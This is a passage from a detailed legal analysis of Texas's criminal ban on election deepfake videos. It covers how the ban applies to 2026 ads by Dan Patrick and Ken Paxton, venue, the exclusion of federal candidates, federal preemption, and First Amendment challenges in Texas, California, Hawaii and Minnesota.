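A rough comparison is the single-publication rule in defamation law, under which a statement published once does not start a new limitation period each time someone reads it. In *Nationwide Bi-Weekly v. Belo* (2007), the federal appeals court that covers Texas predicted that the state's courts would apply the rule to the internet. The rule exists to prevent stale civil claims, so it would not bind a court in a criminal case, but it reflects a common legal view that posting something is a single event.

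The prosecutor's reading would also require campaigns to search their accounts for old deepfakes before every election, because most videos stay online until somebody removes them. Even a campaign that removed its deepfakes might be at risk, because strangers could have made copies that would not exist without the original post. A court reading a criminal statute strictly would probably hold that leaving a video up is not enough unless the legislature has said it is, though critics of deepfakes may think campaigns should carry the burden.

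The answer changes if the campaign reposts the video, pays a platform to promote it again or books more television time during the window. Each of these would be a new act of distribution, even if the campaign had made the video months earlier.

These arguments hardly matter for Patrick's posts on X, because the campaign removed those posts 14 days before the window opened. But the San Antonio Current reported that Patrick had posted the football ad on his social media "accounts", in the plural, and the reported deletions were on X. If a copy stayed up on another account into October, it would raise the same question as Paxton's ad.

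"King James" ran on X and YouTube, and Paxton's campaign is not known to have taken it down or to have rerun it after 4 October. If the campaign only left the ad up, a prosecutor would have had a video that probably met the statutory definition and was available throughout the window, but no new act of publication. If the campaign paid to show it again in October, the timing element would be straightforward, with no need to argue over the meaning of "distributed". Records of ad purchases would show whether it did.

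AI attack ads were still in the news during the window. Shamy surveyed them on 26 October, but the survey opens with older examples, including a video of Cornyn dancing with Crockett and one of Paxton driving to a "Love Shack", which Cornyn's campaign released during their primary. On 31 October, KWBU illustrated its story with an AI-generated image of Talarico from an attack ad, but the caption doesn't identify the ad. Neither Paxton's nor Patrick's campaign is known to have released a new deepfake after 4 October. Older ads may have continued to run, and for a paid ad the date of each showing matters more than the date of the first.

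### Who could bring a case

A sheriff can investigate a complaint, but a prosecutor has to bring the charge. In Travis County, the county attorney normally handles misdemeanors. The Texas Tribune reported that in 2023 that office declined to pursue a drunk-driving charge against Charles Schwertner, a Republican state senator, because it did not have enough evidence.

The Travis County district attorney mainly prosecutes felonies but takes some misdemeanors that involve official misconduct. In April 2026 a grand jury indicted a sheriff's deputy on three counts of official oppression, a Class A misdemeanor like the deepfake offence (Travis County District Attorney's Office, 2026). The deputy allegedly abused his position. It would be hard to describe posting a campaign ad that way, even when the lieutenant governor posts it.

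Travis County was probably the wrong place to try Patrick. Under *Tex. Elec. Code § 251.004*, a defendant who lives in Texas must be tried for this kind of offence in the county where he lives. Patrick's state offices are in Austin, but his political base is the Houston area, which he represented in the state Senate. Unless his legal residence was in Travis County, the sheriff's investigators would have had to pass any case to a prosecutor in another county, who would have decided whether to charge him. This does not make Goodwin's complaint in Austin improper.

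Another venue rule in the Election Code looks more helpful to her but does not cover the ban. Public.Law's *Tex. Election Code Section 273.024* allows prosecution in Travis County when an offence is connected with a statewide election, but only for offences "under this subchapter", which deals with prosecutions by the attorney general. The ban is in a different title of the Code, which has its own venue rule.

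Legislators adopted a similar home-county rule in 2015 for "offenses against public administration". That category includes campaign offences connected with a race for state office, and the Texas Rangers' public integrity unit can investigate them. Under *Tex. Gov't Code § 411.0256*, the case belongs in the county where the defendant lived at the time of the offence, as it does under the Election Code.

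Section 251.004 sets the venue for defendants from outside Texas in Travis County. If an out-of-state consultant and a Texas candidate worked together on an illegal deepfake, prosecutors in two counties might have to handle the same video.

The attorney general could not take over the case on his own. In *State v. Stephens* (2021), the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, the state's highest criminal court, struck down a statute that let the attorney general prosecute election crimes independently, holding that the Texas Constitution gives that power to county and district attorneys. His office can still investigate, and it can help with a prosecution when a local prosecutor asks. Complaints to the office led to the arrests of 15 people in a vote-harvesting investigation in the summer of 2025, according to KSAT's *Former Frio County election judge calls $50M lawsuit ‘witness intimidation’* (2026).

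Paxton was the attorney general in September 2026, so a local prosecutor who wanted the state's help with Patrick's ad would have been asking an official whose own campaign had just released a similar one. The conflict of interest would have been even clearer in a case about "King James", the Paxton campaign's ad.

Local prosecutors sometimes pursue candidates over online deception. In June 2024 the Texas Rangers arrested Taral Patel, a Democratic candidate for county commissioner in Fort Bend County, over allegations that he used a fake account to direct racist comments at himself. Covering Katy News' *Patel arrest warrant reveals why he is charged* reported that a Democratic district attorney's public integrity division was leading the investigation. One of the charges was misrepresentation of identity, a Class A misdemeanor under the section right after the deepfake ban. That offence has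 no 30-day window, and a prosecutor does not have to prove anything about the making of a video.

### Penalties and the lack of a quick remedy

Besides the possible year in jail, the ban carries a fine of up to $4,000, according to Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019). That amount would be negligible for a statewide campaign. Shamy put advertising in the 2026 Senate race alone at more than $500 million. A criminal conviction, or even an arrest a week before the election, would be a much stronger deterrent.

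Prosecutors have two years to file charges after a Class A misdemeanor. If Patrick had committed an offence on 19 September 2026, they would have until September 2028. That is plenty of time to investigate who made a video and why, but it is little help to a candidate who wants the video removed before people vote.

Unlike the Texas ban, Montana's newer law gives candidates a way to get a fake removed, according to the R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. A candidate falsely depicted in an unlabeled deepfake can ask a court to stop its distribution. The state's election regulator can also investigate and fine violators up to $500 for a first violation. Repeat offenders can be criminally prosecuted and face up to two years in state prison after three violations.

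Texas candidates have two options outside the ban, though neither is designed for this situation. Section 273.081 of the Election Code allows a person harmed by a violation of the Code to seek an injunction. A candidate would have to show that the video was illegal, which raises the same disputes about intent and timing, and judges are very reluctant to stop political speech before a trial. A candidate can also file a sworn complaint with the Texas Ethics Commission, which enforces the state's campaign rules and can impose civil penalties, but its process can easily take longer than a campaign.

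Goodwin complained to the sheriff, and the videos came down within a day. If her complaint caused the removal, it worked faster than a court probably would have, even though her legal argument was weak. Publicity may have contributed more to the removal than the threat of prosecution did.

### The record of enforcement

The first well-known attempt to use the ban came six weeks after it took effect. On 17 October 2019, Houston's mayor, Sylvester Turner, called for a criminal investigation of Tony Buzbee's ad about Turner's texts with an intern. The ad was running on television and online 19 days before the city election, within the 30-day window, so Turner did not have Goodwin's timing problem.

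Eric Devlin, a former prosecutor whose forensic company had reviewed the ad for Turner's campaign, told Click2Houston that the disputed graphic was an "artistic rendition of a text message that exists" and that he was not aware of any law Buzbee had broken. Buzbee refused to withdraw the ad and told FOX 26 Houston that he would welcome an investigation. No prosecution is known to have followed.

Matthew Ferraro, then a WilmerHale lawyer who specialised in deepfakes and disinformation, told Route Fifty in 2019 that it was "a fair question how many people are going to be prosecuted" under the ban. He thought legislators were probably trying to make a statement that the behaviour was wrong. Route Fifty also reported that tracing a viral video to its source takes time and money, but that obstacle hardly applied to the September ads, which both campaigns released openly.

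Other states' laws have had few visible results either. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* called them "largely symbolic" and found no apparent prosecutions over manipulated media in what were then the most recent elections. The laws may still deter campaigns from conduct they know is illegal. Blakemore cited the 30-day limit, so Patrick's campaign knew about it by 21 September. But the limit allows a campaign to release a deepfake in early September, let news outlets and supporters spread it, and delete the original before October.

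No one is known to have faced prosecution under the Texas ban in the seven years after it took effect. By early December 2026, neither the sheriff's office nor any prosecutor was known to have charged Patrick in response to Goodwin's complaint or announced a decision not to.

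## Whether a state ban can govern ads in a US Senate race

Patrick was running for a state office, and his campaign's response to Goodwin's complaint, as Leggio reported it, did not question whether a state law could govern his ad. Paxton was running for the US Senate, and press coverage of that race differed on whether the ban applied. The Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, And Super PACs* said that the ban "applies only to state-level races", and Digital Watch's *Deepfakes in campaign ads expose limits of Texas election law* agreed. Neither gave a legal basis. Dale and Tuquero both described the ban in reporting on AI ads about Talarico, without mentioning an exception for federal races. A client alert from the law firm Wiley, *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), lists Texas among the states with bans but doesn't discuss federal races.

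Under Texas law, the ban does not apply to ads that federal candidates publish themselves. It is much less clear what happens when somebody else publishes a deepfake about a federal race.

### What the Election Code excludes

The ban's wording doesn't limit it to state races. It refers to "a candidate" and "an election", and the Election Code's definitions of those terms don't exclude federal office. The ban is in Title 15 of the Code, where the Texas Legislature defined a candidate as someone who takes steps to win "public office". That phrase ordinarily includes a seat in the US Senate.

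Under its opening chapter, the Code applies to all general, special and primary elections held in Texas. The chapter defines a "statewide office" as a federal or state office that voters fill statewide. Voters also elect federal officers in the "general election for state and county officers".

The exclusion comes from a separate provision, Section 251.006, under which Title 15 "does not apply to a candidate for an office of the federal government", except for a duty to file copies of federal campaign documents with the Texas Ethics Commission. Because the exclusion covers the whole title, legislators did not have to repeat it when they added the ban in 2019. Paxton was a candidate for federal office, so the ban did not apply to him.

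State agencies take the same view. The Texas Secretary of State says the Ethics Commission enforces Title 15, including its provisions on political advertising. Since 1993, the commission's rule *Texas Regulations § 20.11 Federal Candidates and Officeholders* has stated that the laws the commission enforces do not apply to federal candidates. The Secretary of State's *Candidate's Guide to Nomination and General Election for 2026* refers federal candidates to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces federal campaign finance law, for questions about campaign finance and advertising. Talarico therefore couldn't have used a sworn complaint to the Ethics Commission as a substitute for prosecution.

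The exclusion also applies to several Senate primary ads. Jasmine Crockett's ad with the apparently AI-made crowd ran inside the 30-day window, but she was a federal candidate. So were Cornyn and Paxton when they released their AI videos of each other. Kat Wall, whose ad featured a synthetic Putin and Xi, was running for the state House, so the exclusion did not apply to her.

### Consultants and outside groups

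Section 251.006 excludes a type of person rather than a type of election. By contrast, Title 14 of the Code, which deals with lawsuits over election results, does not apply to "a general or special election" for the US Senate or House, according to LegalFix's *Section 221.001. Applicability of Title*. If legislators had used that wording in Title 15, the ban would not cover anyone's ad about the Senate race.

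On a literal reading, the ban still covers people who are not federal candidates. A nonprofit such as Citizens for Sanity could commit the offence by publishing a deceptive video of Talarico in October, although Paxton could publish the same video without committing it. A consultant who made the video for Paxton might also be liable, even though Paxton would not be.

Other wording in Title 15 gives this reading some support. Legislators excluded spending on "a campaign for a federal office" from part of the calculation used to define an out-of-state political committee. They would have had little need to do so if the title had nothing to do with federal campaigns.

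But a court might avoid these odd results by reading the exclusion to cover a federal candidate's campaign, including its staff and consultants. The section's heading, "Federal office excluded", supports this reading, although under Texas law a heading does not change what a statute means. An independent group would have a harder time claiming the exclusion. It could ask the court to read the offence strictly, or it could rely on federal law.

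No Texas court is known to have decided how section 251.006 applies to the deepfake ban.

### What federal law displaces

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The Federal Election Campaign Act, the main federal law on campaign money, has an express preemption clause. In the official text published by GovInfo, the Act and the rules made under it displace "any provision of State law with respect to election to Federal office".

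The original Act had largely left state law in place. Congress replaced the earlier provision with the present wording in 1974, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

The clause can't mean everything it seems to mean, because states run federal elections and need laws to do it. The FEC's regulation, 11 CFR 108.7, therefore sorts state laws into two lists. PocketLaw's *Effect on State law* reproduces the list of subjects on which federal law takes over:

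- how committees supporting federal candidates organize and register
- how federal candidates and committees disclose what they receive and spend
- limits on contributions and spending in federal races

The second list, in FindLaw's *Effect on State law*, covers what states may still regulate: how candidates qualify for the ballot, the dates and places of elections, voter registration, candidates' personal financial disclosure, money for party office buildings, and "false registration, voting fraud, theft of ballots, and similar offenses".

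A ban on deceptive videos is not clearly on either list. It does not limit campaign money or require its disclosure, but showing someone a fake video is also different from stealing their ballot. A court would have to decide whether the ban is similar enough to a law against voting fraud and, if it isn't, whether the general clause displaces it anyway.

### The argument that federal law displaces the ban

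The ban is about elections by its terms, because it requires an electoral motive and applies only in the weeks before a vote. In a Senate race, that makes it hard to describe as anything other than a law "with respect to election to Federal office".

The history of the 1974 amendment supports this side even more strongly. The conference report on the final bill says that federal law would occupy the field of criminal penalties for the conduct of federal campaigns, while states could still punish voting fraud and similar crimes. A deceptive campaign ad looks much more like campaign conduct than voting fraud.

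Federal law already prohibits some deceptive campaigning, such as fraudulently claiming to act for a candidate or party in certain circumstances. An ad that attacks an opponent under the attacker's own name is a different kind of deception, but a defendant could still argue that Congress had considered campaign deception and chosen how much of it to punish.

Courts have used the clause to keep several state laws from applying to federal campaigns. In *Weber v. Heaney* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that offered public money to congressional candidates who accepted spending limits. *Teper v. Miller* (1996) barred Georgia from enforcing its ban on fundraising during the legislative session against a state legislator who was running for Congress. Both cases concerned campaign money, which the FEC's regulation expressly reserves to federal law, so they are of limited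 help to a defendant when the state law concerns the content of a video.

FEC Advisory Opinion 2012-10 comes closer. It considered a New Hampshire law that required callers to identify who was behind "push polls", calls that spread negative information about a candidate while posing as surveys. The opinion concluded that federal law displaced this requirement when the surveys were about federal candidates. Like Texas, New Hampshire was trying to protect voters from a misleading campaign tactic. But its law required disclosure, which federal law covers in detail, and the Texas ban doesn't. An advisory opinion also doesn't bind a state criminal court.

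Election lawyers have applied the same reasoning to deepfakes. In *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations*, Meredith McCoy, a former FEC attorney, and Ovtchinnikova (2024) considered Minnesota's deepfake law, which expressly covers federal candidates. They thought it "unlikely that it could be legally applied" to communications about those candidates. They did not explain this conclusion or extend it to Texas, but the two laws are similar enough that their view counts against the Texas ban.

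### The argument that the ban survives

Courts, including the federal appeals court that covers Texas, have often read the preemption clause more narrowly than its words suggest. In *Karl Rove & Co. v. Thornburgh* (1994), a political consultant sued a former Senate candidate over his campaign's unpaid bills. The appeals court held that the federal Act did not prevent the use of state law to decide whether the candidate was personally liable. In *Janvey v. Democratic Senatorial Campaign Committee* (2013), it let a receiver use a Texas law to recover contributions that Allen Stanford had made to national party committees with money from his Ponzi scheme.

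Two other decisions concern deceptive fundraising. A Michigan court upheld the state fraud convictions of a man whose political committees misled donors during the 2000 presidential race, and a federal appeals court left the convictions in place in *Dewald v. Wriggelsworth* (2014). In *WinRed v. Ellison* (2023), another appeals court allowed Minnesota to use its consumer protection law to investigate a Republican fundraising platform over pre-checked boxes that signed donors up for recurring payments.

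A prosecutor could argue from these cases that a state can still punish deception that helps a federal campaign. If Texas can prosecute someone for using a false story to raise money from donors, it seems strange that it can't also prosecute someone who uses a false video to win votes.

But the laws in all four cases applied to people in general. Contract, theft and consumer protection laws apply to a campaign just as they do to a shop. The Texas ban applies only to people trying to affect an election, so an office worker who makes a deceptive video of a colleague does not commit the offence, however much harm the video does.

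Some precedent supports upholding a state's election-specific law in a federal race. *Reeder v. Kansas City Board of Police Commissioners* (1984) upheld a Missouri law that barred Kansas City police officers from making political contributions, even to federal candidates. But Missouri was regulating its own police force, and Texas has no comparable relationship with a Senate candidate or an outside group.

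A prosecutor might have a stronger argument under the words "voting fraud" and "similar offenses", because a convincing fake can affect a result as surely as false registrations can. However, every offence named on the list interferes with registering to vote or casting a ballot. A deepfake of an election official announcing the wrong voting date would fit that description well, but one of Talarico reading false scripture would not, because it affects what voters think of him and leaves them free to vote.

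Ohio once enforced a broader law against false campaign statements in congressional races. In 2010, an Ohio Elections Commission panel found probable cause against the Susan B. Anthony List, an anti-abortion group, over its claims about Congressman Steve Driehaus. Federal courts later struck the law down on First Amendment grounds, so the case doesn't establish that Ohio was entitled to apply it to a federal race.

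For a video like Paxton's, the stronger argument is that federal law displaces the state ban, mainly because the ban singles out election conduct and the 1974 negotiators put the conduct of federal campaigns under federal law. But courts have read the clause narrowly, so displacement is far from certain. No court is known to have decided whether the federal Act displaces a state deepfake law, and no FEC advisory opinion is known to have addressed one. The appeals court's decisions would not bind the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals, whose ruling in a Texas prosecution would be final unless the US Supreme Court took the case.

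### Paxton's ad

Texas could not have prosecuted Paxton under the ban for "King James", whatever the video showed and whenever it ran, because Section 251.006 excludes campaigns for federal office. A court would not need to decide whether federal law preempts the ban. If legislators repealed the exclusion, Paxton would still have a good preemption defence.

Talarico responded publicly to the ad and promised not to use AI in his own advertising, according to CBS News' *James Talarico says Ken Paxton is "lying to the people of Texas"*. A criminal complaint like Goodwin's would have had no legal basis.

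Whether federal law displaces the state ban would have mattered more if an outside group had released "King James" in October. The state exclusion might not have protected the group, so its case could have depended on that question.

### Talarico in Patrick's ad

Patrick is running for lieutenant governor, a state office, so section 251.006 does not exclude him, and the federal preemption clause does not apply to a prosecution over his race against Goodwin. His football ad is more complicated because its tofu scene shows Talarico, a federal candidate.

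The ban covers fakes of any real person, so Talarico's presence does not exempt the ad. The exclusion is for federal candidates who would otherwise have to obey Title 15, and Patrick was not a federal candidate. A prosecutor could rely on Patrick's intent to injure Goodwin and use the tofu scene only as further evidence that the video showed invented events.

Under a 2002 federal law, a state candidate who pays for a public communication attacking a named federal candidate must use money raised within federal limits, even if the ad also mentions state candidates. The rule generally does not cover unpaid posts on the candidate's own social media account, so it probably did not apply to Patrick's post on X, though it might have if he had bought television time for the ad. Either way, the rule concerns how the ad is funded, and it gives Patrick little basis for claiming that Texas can't punish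 deception about Goodwin.

The answer would be less clear if Patrick had posted only the Talarico scene. A prosecutor could still connect it to the state race by arguing that Patrick meant to hurt Goodwin by association, since his caption placed her in a "socialist squad". If the evidence showed only that he was trying to help Paxton win, the prosecution would be about a federal election, and Patrick could raise the same preemption defence as an outside group. He could also argue that Talarico was not "a candidate" whom Title 15 protects. That argument is weak, because the title's definition includes anyone seeking public office, and the ban separately covers intent to influence "the result of an election".

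## Whether the ban is constitutional

No court is known to have decided whether the Texas ban violates the First Amendment. In 2024, the state's highest criminal court struck down another offence in the same section of the Election Code, and federal judges have since ruled against deepfake laws in California and Hawaii. The Texas ban is narrower than those laws in most respects, but it would probably still be struck down, because a state must pass a very demanding test before it can punish false political speech.

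### Why the First Amendment protects political lies

In the leading case, *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted six to three to strike down a federal law that made it a crime to lie about holding the Medal of Honor. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed the medal at a public meeting. The case did not involve campaign ads. Four of the six justices in the majority refused to treat falsehood as a general exception to free speech, because the government could then list subjects on which lying was illegal. The other two, Justices Breyer and Kagan, applied a more lenient test but agreed that the law went too far.

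When a law restricts political speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored, meaning that no less restrictive measure would serve that interest equally well. Courts normally presume that a statute is valid, but they presume that this kind of law is invalid. The Texas ban restricts speech by content, because whether a video breaks it depends on what the video shows.

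Fraud and defamation laws punish lies that harm somebody. A fraud victim must have relied on the lie and lost something as a result, and a defamation plaintiff's reputation must have been damaged. A politician who sues for defamation must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. The ban doesn't require harm, so a campaign could commit the offence with a video that fooled nobody, as long as its maker intended to fool people.

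Accuracy also matters less under the ban than in defamation law. If Talarico sued over "King James", Paxton could argue that the ad was substantially true, but a state candidate charged under the ban over a similar ad could not use that defense. Texas therefore can't defend the ban simply as an application of defamation law to videos.

A defendant can argue that a law is unconstitutional as written (a facial challenge) or just that it is unconstitutional in their own circumstances (an as-applied challenge). Texas defendants can bring a facial challenge before trial, but they usually have to wait for the trial to bring an as-applied one. Patrick would have had a strong as-applied challenge over the football ad, because the Supreme Court protected an outlandish parody of a public figure in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988).

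### Ex parte Stafford

The closest Texas precedent is a criminal case over text messages. In April 2021 John Morgan Stafford, a Democratic activist who had once run for Plano City Council, sent texts identifying the Republicans in officially nonpartisan local races. The indictment alleged that he made the texts look as if they came from a Republican or conservative campaign and that he wanted to affect the elections of six named candidates.

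Prosecutors charged Stafford under section 255.004(b), two subsections above the ban. That subsection makes it a crime to knowingly represent that a campaign message "emanates from a source other than its true source". Stafford asked the trial court to dismiss the charge, arguing that subsection (b) was unconstitutional on its face. The trial court refused, but the Dallas court of appeals reversed that decision in May 2023.

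Writing for the appeals court in *Ex parte Stafford*, Garcia (2023) accepted that Texas had a compelling interest in honest elections but objected that the offence covered much more than dishonesty. It applied to anyone who "represents" something about a message's source, and a representation can be true. In her reading, a man who correctly posts that a candidate is a Democrat without naming the source of the post could face prosecution, as could party volunteers who send texts through software that hides their phone numbers.

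Anonymous speakers could too, although the Supreme Court had protected them in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), when it struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign literature. Garcia noted that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the Federalist Papers as "Publius" and that Mitt Romney had posted online as "Pierre Delecto".

The state replied that subsection (b) required both an intent to affect the election and knowledge that the stated source was wrong. Garcia thought these requirements did little to protect people before prosecutors charged them, and that by then "the damage is done". She also faulted the state for relying on "common sense" rather than empirical evidence to show that it needed the offence.

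The state then petitioned the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals to review the case. The Texas State Prosecuting Attorney's *Stafford, John Morgan, Ex parte* (2023) summarizes the state's argument that subsection (b) did not require anyone to identify a source and only prohibited naming a false one. The court rejected that argument on 4 September 2024, and eight of its nine judges voted to strike the offence down.

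McClure (2024), in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford*, wrote the majority opinion for six judges. He agreed that the state had a compelling interest in preventing dishonest conduct that harms elections, but he found four phrases in subsection (b) too broad:

- **"Injure a candidate or influence the result of an election."** Influencing elections is the essence of political speech, so this intent excludes hardly anything. It would even cover somebody who urges people to vote on Saturday.
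- **"Represents."** The Code does not define the word, and it is not limited to false statements.
- **"In a campaign communication."** A message only has to relate to a campaign, which may depend on how the recipient interprets it.
- **"True source."** The Code does not define this either, and naming the right source does not make a dishonest message any more honest.

McClure added that the offence did not require a misstatement to be material, so a trivial one could count, and that it made no exception for people who repost a message. He also pointed to section 255.005, the neighbouring offence of misrepresenting one's identity, as a narrower way to reach the same dirty tricks. He was more cautious than Garcia about counter-speech, or answering a lie publicly. Garcia saw no reason to think it inadequate, while McClure allowed that it "might not be a less restrictive means" against a false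 source.

Keller's (2024) concurrence in *Ex parte John Morgan Stafford*, which three other judges joined, concentrated on parody. She argued that a satirist who puts invented words in a candidate's mouth describes those words as coming from the candidate, who is not their true source. On her reading, Patrick's football ad would have violated subsection (b) even in September, because that offence had no 30-day window. But she gave that reading as a reason to strike the offence down, and suggested that legislators might have saved it by defining "represents" more narrowly, as something like "assert as fact".

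Judge Kevin Yeary, the only dissenter, thought his colleagues had read the offence in the way most likely to make it unconstitutional. According to the Federalist Society's *Texas Court Confronts Misleading Political Communications and the First Amendment* (2024), he would have limited it to messages that falsely name a real person or organization as their source. He considered such messages arguably a kind of fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect.

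Two days after the ruling, the state's association of prosecutors, TDCAA (2024), told its members how hard it is to restrict political speech with a law that survives a First Amendment challenge. The association thought legislators might try to narrow subsection (b). The Texas Legislature's online copy of the Code still contains the old wording.

### Whether the reasoning covers the ban

The ruling struck down only subsection (b), so the ban in subsection (d) remains in force. In May 2024, after the Dallas decision but before the final ruling, Guidry predicted that the ban would probably survive a challenge because it targets a well-defined kind of deception. The ban's wording avoids several of the faults that McClure found.

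| Point | Subsection (b) | The ban | Does the objection carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | "injure a candidate or influence the result of an election" | The same words | Yes |
| Falsehood | "Knowingly represents", which includes true statements | "Intent to deceive", and an action that "did not occur" | Mostly no |
| Medium | Anything written or spoken that relates to a campaign | Video only | No |
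| Key term | "True source", undefined | "Deep fake video", defined | Partly |
| Materiality | Not required | Not required | Yes |
| Reposts | No exception | The accused must also have created the video | No |
| Timing | Any time | Within 30 days of an election | No |

The most important difference concerns falsehood. McClure called it a fatal flaw that subsection (b) covered messages that were "not arguably false or misleading". Under the ban, a prosecutor must prove that the event in the video never happened and that its maker wanted to deceive people. These requirements come close to Keller's suggested limit to assertions of fact.

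But the definition of a deep fake video leaves some uncertainty, because it refers to what a video "appears to depict", and McClure was troubled by an offence that depended on how people perceived a message. On the broader reading of "deceive", the ban would also cover much satire and have much the same problem as subsection (b). A judge who wanted to uphold the ban would therefore choose the narrow reading, which requires an intent to pass the footage off as real. Keller warned that courts should narrow a statute only when its wording readily allows it, but this wording probably does.

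The ban also has no materiality requirement, so it isn't limited to deception that could plausibly change a vote. This would be harder to fix, because a judge could read in such a limit only by adding words that legislators left out. Cornyn's AI video of Wesley Hunt with a Pomeranian came close to meeting the law's definition of a deepfake, but a court would struggle to find a compelling interest in protecting Texans from a false belief about something as minor as a congressman's dog.

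McClure's point about section 255.005 helps Texas here. That offence covers people who misrepresent their own identity or that of whoever they are working for. Paxton and Patrick released their ads openly, so it would not have applied to either man. Texas can truthfully argue that no other offence in the Election Code prohibits what the ban prohibits, an argument it could not make for subsection (b).

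### California's two laws

California's AB 2839 covered realistic digital fakes of candidates that were "reasonably likely" to harm their reputation or chances of winning. It also covered certain fakes about election officials and voting equipment. Anyone who received such content could sue for damages. Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos as "Mr Reagan", challenged the law after creating a parody ad with a synthetic Kamala Harris. The satirical news site The Babylon Bee and the content creator Kelly Chang Rickert also challenged it.

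In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held that California's AB 2839 violated the First Amendment both on its face and as applied to three plaintiffs. He accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire and expert evidence that deepfakes can influence voters. But he thought the state could have used existing law, such as defamation, written a narrower law against false statements about when and where to vote, or relied on fact-checking. The plaintiffs' expert testified that X users' Community Notes and the chatbot Grok were already flagging misinformation on a large scale.

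Mendez objected to two other features of AB 2839 that the Texas ban lacks. The California law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. The Texas ban covers any intent to influence a result, so a flattering fake can violate it too. Mendez also ruled AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague, because people can disagree about whether a video helps or hurts a campaign. California's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video.

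Mendez's treatment of intent is much worse for Texas. California argued that falsehoods meant to deceive and manipulate voters cause the kind of harm a state may punish. He replied that an intent to deceive is not enough under *Alvarez*, because even knowing lies have constitutional protection. If a Texas court agreed, the ban's intent requirement would protect parodists but would not make the ban constitutional.

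AB 2839 allowed parody that carried a disclaimer, but Mendez found the disclaimer requirement unconstitutional too. The required text was so large that it would often have filled the screen, and he wrote that a mandatory label "would kill the joke". His order stops California's attorney general and secretary of state from enforcing AB 2839 against the three plaintiffs, but it doesn't formally protect anyone else.

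Nine days earlier, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California had entered judgment against a companion law, AB 2655, on different grounds. That law would have required social media platforms to remove candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Mendez held that it conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that shields online services from most liability for their users' posts. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment.

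The AB 2655 judgment neither supports nor undermines the Texas ban, because the Texas ban punishes the person who makes and publishes a video. Section 230 would not have protected Patrick's campaign from a charge over its own ad.

### Hawaii's ruling in 2026

Hawaii's law, Act 191, made it a crime to distribute "materially deceptive media" with reckless disregard of the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. It covered still images and audio as well as video. It applied from the first working day of February in each even-numbered year until the general election, about nine months later. A first violation was normally a petty misdemeanor. Media with a disclaimer was exempt, but in a video the disclaimer had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text.

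The Babylon Bee also challenged this law, together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who posts about politics to a few thousand followers. O'Brien wanted to share an AI image of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's Democratic governor, Josh Green. She said she would not share it because she was unwilling to add a disclaimer or risk punishment. Hawaii conceded that both plaintiffs planned to engage in protected political speech.

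On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled for the plaintiffs in *The Babylon Bee, LLC v. Lopez* (2026). She found that Hawaii's election deepfake law violated the First and Fourteenth Amendments and permanently barred its enforcement, according to State and Federal Communications' *Hawaii’s Election Deepfake Law Struck Down* (2026). *Regulating Political Deepfakes* (Calvert, 2026) describes the ruling as an important victory for satire over an excessively broad law.

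Texas could fairly easily distinguish its ban from Hawaii's law. A person could violate Hawaii's law by recklessly sharing a picture that someone else had made, at almost any time in an election year, but doing the same in Texas would not violate the ban. The California and Hawaii rulings come from federal trial courts and do not bind courts in Texas, but they are still the fullest guide to how judges think about such laws.

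### Minnesota's unresolved cases

Minnesota's law resembles the Texas ban more closely. According to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*, it criminalizes sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election or a party's nominating convention if the person knows it is a deepfake and intends to injure a candidate or influence the result. The video must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it.

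Kohls challenged this law too, in *Kohls v. Ellison*, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his Harris video. A federal judge refused to block the law in January 2025. According to States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*, the judge held that the law does not cover clearly unbelievable content, such as parody, and that Kohls had not shown it would apply to him. States United represents Minnesota's attorney general in the appeal.

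A federal appeals court upheld the refusal on 9 February 2026 without deciding whether the law is constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog written mostly by law professors, explains that the court held that Kohls lacked standing, the right to sue, which requires a real injury at stake. He argued that the law would deter people from sharing his work, but he had no evidence of this, and users had reposted the video more than 240,000 times.

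Franson did have standing, because she had reposted the same video without a label and a reasonable person could have believed it. She lost because she waited 16 months after the law passed to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court thought the delay undercut her claim of urgency.

The difference between Kohls and Franson shows why a rule against sharing is risky. A parody can lose its label as it spreads, and someone who then shares it as a joke may be breaking the law. The Texas ban avoids this problem because it would not apply to someone like Franson, who did not create the video. In March the Liberty Justice Center (2026), a libertarian legal group, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. No decision on that request is known.

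X brought its own case, *X Corp. v. Ellison*. Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025) reported that the judge put X's First Amendment claim on hold until the appeal in *Kohls* was over, but let the company argue that Section 230 overrides the state law. She rejected that argument in December 2025 because X had not shown that the law threatened it. *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law* (Weld, 2025) also attributes the ruling to standing. FindLaw reports that she dismissed a Fourteenth Amendment claim as well and that the First Amendment claim is still pending.

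Minnesota has therefore kept its law without winning the constitutional argument, so these rulings don't show that a court would uphold the Texas ban.

### The best case for the Texas ban

The first argument for the ban's constitutionality is that it restricts little speech. It doesn't cover people who make parodies, repost other people's videos, or publish in September, before a November election. Texas also doesn't let private citizens sue for damages under the ban. California's law allowed such suits, which Mendez considered one of its worst features.

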